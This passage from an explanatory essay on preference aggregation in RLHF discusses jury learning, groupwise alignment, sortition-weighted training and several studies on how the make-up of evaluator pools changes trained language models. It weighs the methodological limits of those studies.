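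Group size makes no difference under this rule. If the smaller group were 1% of the pool and no compromise answer existed, the chatbot would still give that group's preferred answer half the time, and the average benefit would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. A group that is hard to please would also dominate the training. The rule also requires scores that mean the same thing in every group, but a reward model fitted to one group's comparisons shows only how that group ranks answers and how consistently it chooses between them.

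A developer could instead give each group's score a fixed weight and train on the total. *MPO* (2025) says both methods have notable practical limitations. Fixed weights keep the smallest group from setting the result, but they can bring back the original problem. With weights of 70% and 30%, always giving A scores 0.7 and always giving the compromise scores 0.6, so training favours A.

### Choosing a jury when the model is used

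Developers can also postpone deciding whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each individual in a dataset would judge something new. The user then sets how many seats on an imaginary jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system fills the seats at random from the people who qualify and averages their predicted verdicts. It repeats this for many juries and takes the median of the averages.

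Suppose 90% of a pool belong to a large church and 10% belong to a small one. Members of the large church rate a joke about the small church 2 out of 10 for offensiveness, while members of the small church rate it 8. The pool's average is 2.6, but a jury of twelve with six members from each church would average 5. A moderator could use that jury for jokes about religion and a different one for medical claims, without collecting any new judgements.

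However, the verdicts are predictions, and Orlikowski and colleagues found demographics a poor guide to individuals, so the system needs many judgements from each potential juror. If the pool has only four members of the small church, its six seats will be filled with those four people's predicted opinions, some of them used more than once. Everyone can see that the church has half the seats, but not that only four people's opinions fill them.

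### Different answers for different people

The methods described so far produce one chatbot for everyone. If groups want different answers, the developer could instead give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how to do this when groups overlap, so that an older user who is also a nurse still gets one answer. Their method learns from one comparison per person and gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, that group's loss can fall almost to zero.

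The new method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the best single choice for the worst-served group would have given that group 28% more benefit than it got. Under the new method, the figure was only 8%. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, perhaps from the user's settings or saved conversations. That may be acceptable for coffee, but many people would object to a company recording their religion to decide which jokes to tell them.

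Coffee is also an easy case because one person's choice of coffee doesn't affect anyone else. In the town where members of each church enjoy jokes about the other, a chatbot that told each group the jokes it liked would get a perfect score while insulting both churches.

A single chatbot can also give more than one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting rules that pick several winners, which the chatbot could present as a list. This would suit the question about basic income, where a user can read the case for and against. It doesn't work when the choice is whether to answer at all, because a chatbot can't both tell a joke and refuse to tell it. Conitzer and colleagues also mention choosing among answers at random, so that no view always wins. People who ask the same controversial question could then get different answers by chance, which is fair in the long run but hard to explain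 to any one of them.

### Who sets the weights

All these alternatives require somebody to define the groups, set the floor or fill the seats on the jury, and that person may have more power over the chatbot's values than any evaluator. If a moderator blocks jokes that score above 4 for offensiveness, the joke in the earlier example is allowed when the small church has three seats on the jury, because it scores 3.5. With five seats for the church, the joke scores 4.5 and is blocked, although no evaluator has changed their mind. Scores that multiply approval across groups can be influenced in the same way.

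Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that such settings concentrate power in whoever controls them, but reply that ordinary RLHF has weights too. The developer sets them, often without noticing, by deciding whom to recruit and how much work to give each person. In Anthropic's early data, about 20 people had most of the weight. Nobody had argued that they should, and outsiders couldn't easily object because the choice wasn't written down.

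This is a good reply to anyone who thinks pooling all the judgements is neutral, but it is less reassuring about developers that already know what result they want. A company can change a jury in seconds, without the weeks and expense of recruiting a new pool, so it could try twenty juries and publish the one whose verdicts it liked. A developer can make this harder by announcing the groups and weights before it collects any judgements. The random rule needs a similar precaution, because evaluators have a reason to lie if their answers can affect their weights.

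A developer could also apply several rules to the same judgements and publish the results. If the Borda count, Nash learning and a rule for the worst-off group all select the same answer, the choice of rule hardly matters for that question. If they select different answers, as they could for the first novel, the judgements alone don't determine what the chatbot should do, and the developer has to defend its choice of rule.

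## Whether the make-up of the pool changes the trained model

Recruiting evaluators carefully and combining their judgements by a defensible rule could still make little difference to the resulting chatbot. A model picks up habits from the vast amount of text it is first trained on, and a few thousand judgements may shift those habits only slightly. The cleanest test is to train two copies of one model on judgements from different evaluators, keep everything else the same, and compare how the copies behave. Two recent studies come close to this.

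### Letting a small group choose for everyone

A simpler test leaves out training and checks whether different people would choose different models from a fixed set. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides data for this test, collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They picked their own topics, with some encouragement to discuss values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Two parts of the pool roughly matched the American and British censuses on age, gender and ethnicity.

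Models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small model from Mistral ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation is due to chance, because which of the top ten models came first also varied between random samples of 100 people.

The researchers then simulated letting a small panel choose a model for the whole American sample. They drew each panel from that sample and had it choose the model its members rated highest on average. They then measured the chosen model's average rating across the whole sample, and how often people preferred its answers to the others on the screen. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 or over.

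Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people disliked. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. For example, Americans as a whole were worse off when 100 men chose the model than when 100 people from the full sample did.

The all-white panels had a stranger result. They did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but non-white people did worse. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose three-quarters of a population is white, and two models get these average ratings:

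| | White people | Everyone else | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| Model B | 66 | 60 | 64.5 |

An all-white panel sees a four-point gap and will usually choose A, but a representative panel sees a gap of only half a point, so it will often choose B by chance. The population's average rating is therefore slightly higher under the white panel, even though people who are not white lose ten points whenever A wins. A developer that looked only at the average would conclude that the white panel was better.

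The simulation probably slightly overstates how well representative panels do. The American sample had only a few hundred people, so many of those whose satisfaction the researchers measured had also helped choose the model. Kirk and colleagues also found that the most popular model would win only 45% of the time against three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but it means no panel could have satisfied most people by choosing one of these models for everyone.

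### Training on one group's ratings at a time

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different people's judgements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

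The groups rated the answers differently. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than white participants', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'.

The researchers then trained two copies of each of seven small open models, one on women's toxicity ratings and one on men's. They did the same with ratings of emotional awareness, comparing liberals with conservatives and white participants with Black participants. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so a difference in the amount of data can't explain the results. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers on a scale from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

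The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', or about five more passing answers in every hundred, and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Training on ratings of one quality had no clear effect on the other.

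These differences are harder to interpret. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. Perhaps stricter evaluators teach a model more. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini grades emotional awareness more as white liberals do, in which case models trained on their ratings would score higher even if Black users preferred the other models. Two human experts checked 50 of the answers and agreed with the AI grader 85% of the time. Random errors would mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias towards one group's taste would not. A blind comparison in which Black and white participants judged both sets of models would help settle this.

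The seven models are also not seven independent tests, because they all learned from the same people. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Another 138 people might have produced a different result. Orlikowski and colleagues checked their predictions against random groups of the same size, and a similar check here would have shown how much two models differ when they are trained on random groups. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

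### Who judges and how the judgements are used

Ali and colleagues also varied how they processed the toxicity ratings. Compared with a model that had no extra training, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while taking a majority vote on each answer lowered it by only 0.158. It would be unfair to set these figures beside the 0.035 for women and men, which compares two trained models. The fair comparison is the difference of 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote:

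| Change in training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Direct preference optimisation instead of a reinforcement learning method called GRPO | 0.139 |

The last comparison comes from models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. On this evidence, the method of combining ratings mattered more than twice as much as the evaluators' gender, and the learning algorithm about four times as much.

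The researchers conclude that disagreement carries information about safety, and that including more views makes models safer. Differences in the amount of training data could also explain their results. The training sets appear to have been very unequal in size, because keeping every rating left 5,475 ratings, while a majority vote left one label for each of 1,761 answers. A fifth method, which kept only the answers that everyone had rated identically, lowered toxicity by just 0.039. Evaluators disagreed about 85% of the answers, so this method had only around 260 to learn from.

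The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either, because averaging the ratings also left one label per answer, yet it lowered toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. An average doesn't preserve disagreement, but like keeping every rating, it uses everyone's rating. Suppose three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5. The average rounds to 3, while a majority vote has no winner and, under the researchers' rule, one of the three ratings is picked at random. With about three evaluators per answer, this must have happened often, which would explain why a majority vote did little better than using one person's rating (0.158 against 0.146). The result is a good reason not to discard ratings, but weaker evidence that minority views in particular made the models safer.

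### A panel drawn by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested whether a representative panel produces a better model than a convenience sample. They trained versions of Meta's Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on the PRISM conversations. One version learned from all 1,394 people with usable ratings, another from the 230 in PRISM's representative American sample, and a third from a panel of 145 people drawn with LEXIMIN, the lottery method that makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. The quotas matched American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

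The fourth version used everyone's ratings but weighted each person by their chance of being on such a panel. If $L_i$ measures how badly a model fits person $i$'s choices, $\pi_i$ is that person's chance of selection and $k$ is the size of the panel, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{panel}}\right]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i L_i$$

The left side is the average misfit over all the panels the lottery could draw, and the right side is the misfit for the weighted pool. Training on the weighted pool therefore resembles training on every possible panel at once.

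To judge the results, the researchers turned to the constitution that *Collective Constitutional AI* had gathered from the American public. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of its 75 clauses. Every model answered all 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers five times, with the order shuffled each time. A model earned four points for each first place and none for each last place. The results for the largest Llama model were:

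| Training data | People | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery-drawn panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| Representative American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No extra training | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for the two smaller models. The panel's model beat the one trained on everyone in 62% of direct comparisons, while the weighted version beat that same baseline in only 52%.

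Sana and colleagues credit the panel's success to the way they achieved representativeness, but most of its lead probably came from something else. By their own formula, the weighted pool represents the average of all panels, so it should do about as well as a typical panel if representativeness explained the panel's success. Instead, it finished far behind the panel and only just ahead of the unweighted pool.

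Repetition is one possible explanation. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the smaller datasets were reused more often. Training used each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times, each of the American sample's about 12 times, and each of the full pool's twice. The models rank in the same order. The researchers partly addressed this by training versions on the two smaller datasets for fewer steps, until they had moved about as far from the original model as the others. The ranking didn't change, and the panel's lead over the American sample shrank only from 0.34 to 0.32 points. But the panel's comparisons were still used 12 or 13 times each. A random panel of 145 people, with no quotas, would have been a better check.

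The panel also gave each member equal weight, whereas the unweighted pool gave more weight to people who had supplied more comparisons. The weighted pool counted people more evenly too, so its small advantage may have had nothing to do with demographics. The prompts also varied with the pool, because PRISM's participants chose their own topics. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and women talked more about gender, so the subjects a model is trained on depend on whose conversations are used.

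The researchers drew only one panel, and a second might have ranked lower. Their margins of error account for chance in the judging but not in the selection of the panel. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, because PRISM had too few Americans to fill the quotas. It would be odd if this panel represented American values better than 230 people from an American sample.

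The way the answers were judged further limits the conclusion. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times with fairly consistent results, but no members of the public checked whether they agreed with its rankings. The clauses were also in the constitution because people in both of the main opinion groups approved of them. A panel that reflected the public's divisions more accurately would therefore have little advantage on a test about what nearly everyone wants.

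### When the answers are too alike

The answers shown to evaluators limit which views they can express. Besides the shortage of traditional answers, Zhang and colleagues found few that expressed survival values, which put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. They estimated that the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences on these two dimensions.

They then tested whether training could overcome this. Using PRISM's prompts, they tried four methods, including direct preference optimisation, to move models towards traditional, secular, survival or self-expression values. All four worked poorly when the models were trained on PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models. Sana and colleagues trained on the same answers, so members of their panel may have had views that they could not express.

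To remedy this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. All the training methods then worked better, and one model prompted this way did better than ordinary sampling from 21 models.

Suppose a pool makes 1,000 choices, and people who prefer traditional answers make 400 of them. If only 15% of the sets include a traditional answer, those people can choose one 60 times. Recruiting twice as many of them would raise this to 120. Showing the same people more varied answers, so that 60% of the sets include a traditional one, would raise it to 240. A developer that wants to hear from religious evaluators may therefore get more for its money by changing the answers they see than by recruiting more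 of them.

This may also help explain why differences between groups of participants affected the trained model in Ali and colleagues' experiment. They used a model without safety training and, for most of the answers, told it to write as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a supporter of equality, which gave participants plenty to disagree about.

A model that tries to vary its answers may produce a caricature of a traditional one, which traditional people would reject for good reason. The evidence that the remedy works also depends on another AI judge, GPT-4o, which labelled the values in test answers correctly 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a new public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.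 Most experiments on pools so far have had to rely on much smaller or less varied data, so the new dataset should make better ones possible.

### Groups that models match badly

Even when evaluators give varied answers, the model they have to change starts out closer to some people than to others. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models from the Llama and Qwen families with people who had rated offensive comments. It looked especially at cases where a model gave a comment a label that none of the comment's human evaluators had chosen. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in these cases.

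The researchers summarised each person by how unlikely their labels were according to the model, and the model by how unlikely the human labels were in cases where its label differed from all of them. They then selected the quarter of evaluators whose summaries were most similar to the model's. If a group were typical of the pool, about 25% of its members would be in that quarter. For the largest group, 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, the figure was usually 21% to 22%, the lowest of the ten groups compared. For women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, it was 28% or 29%.

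Lai and colleagues conclude that adding people from a group is not enough to make models match its views. They suspect the mismatch starts earlier, with training text that contains too little from sub-Saharan Africa. This may be true, but the study doesn't test whether recruiting more African evaluators would help, because nobody trained these models on the pool's ratings.

The mismatch is also uncertain. A random quarter of the pool would include about 42 of the 169 men, give or take six, and the quarter nearest the models included about 36. The researchers report that randomised scores gave significantly different results from the real ones, but chance would often produce a gap about as large as the one for this group. The pattern appeared when they summarised the models using three other datasets, but it varied widely when they used the dataset that these evaluators had rated. One Llama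 model had 13% of the young African men in its nearest quarter, while another had 27%, which made this group its second-best match.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked for similar patterns in seven reward models from five projects. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 social groups.

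How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On PRISM's participants, the best scored 0.93 out of 1 and the worst 0.73. But the seven models tended to match the same groups better or worse, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably move the scores towards that group's views.

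The similar rankings could mean that the projects used similar evaluators, or that their models had learned from similar text. The formula may also have contributed, because a model whose scores barely differ gives every answer nearly the same percentage and so looks closest to the groups that are most evenly divided. Elle tested finished reward models and didn't vary who had trained them, so the results can't separate these explanations.

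### Comparisons still to be made

None of these six studies trained one model on experts' judgements and another on a representative sample's judgements of the same answers. Ali and colleagues ask how developers should balance experts against users, but all their evaluators came from the same online panel. None of the studies compared a pool screened for agreement with the developer with an unscreened one, or people who had discussed the questions with people who had judged alone.

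The trained models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned from far less data than a large company would use. More intensive training could enlarge the effect of a pool's make-up, since it can lead a model to almost always give the answer that only a narrow majority of evaluators preferred. Later training on other tasks could instead erase the effect.

A useful experiment could start with health questions, such as whether someone with a tight chest should go to hospital. Physicians, screened contractors, a deliberately varied group and a representative sample would all judge the same varied answers. Each kind of pool would supply the same number of judgements, combined by the same rule. The researchers would need several separate pools of each kind, because with only one of each, any difference might come from the particular people recruited.

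Who judges the finished models would matter just as much. Physicians might prefer the model that physicians had trained, and the public might prefer the model the public had trained. The researchers could have all four groups judge every model without telling them who had trained it, and separately check facts such as whether an answer missed an emergency. The developer's choice would be easy if every group preferred the same model, but if each preferred the model trained by people like them, the developer would have to decide whose preferences should count on that question.
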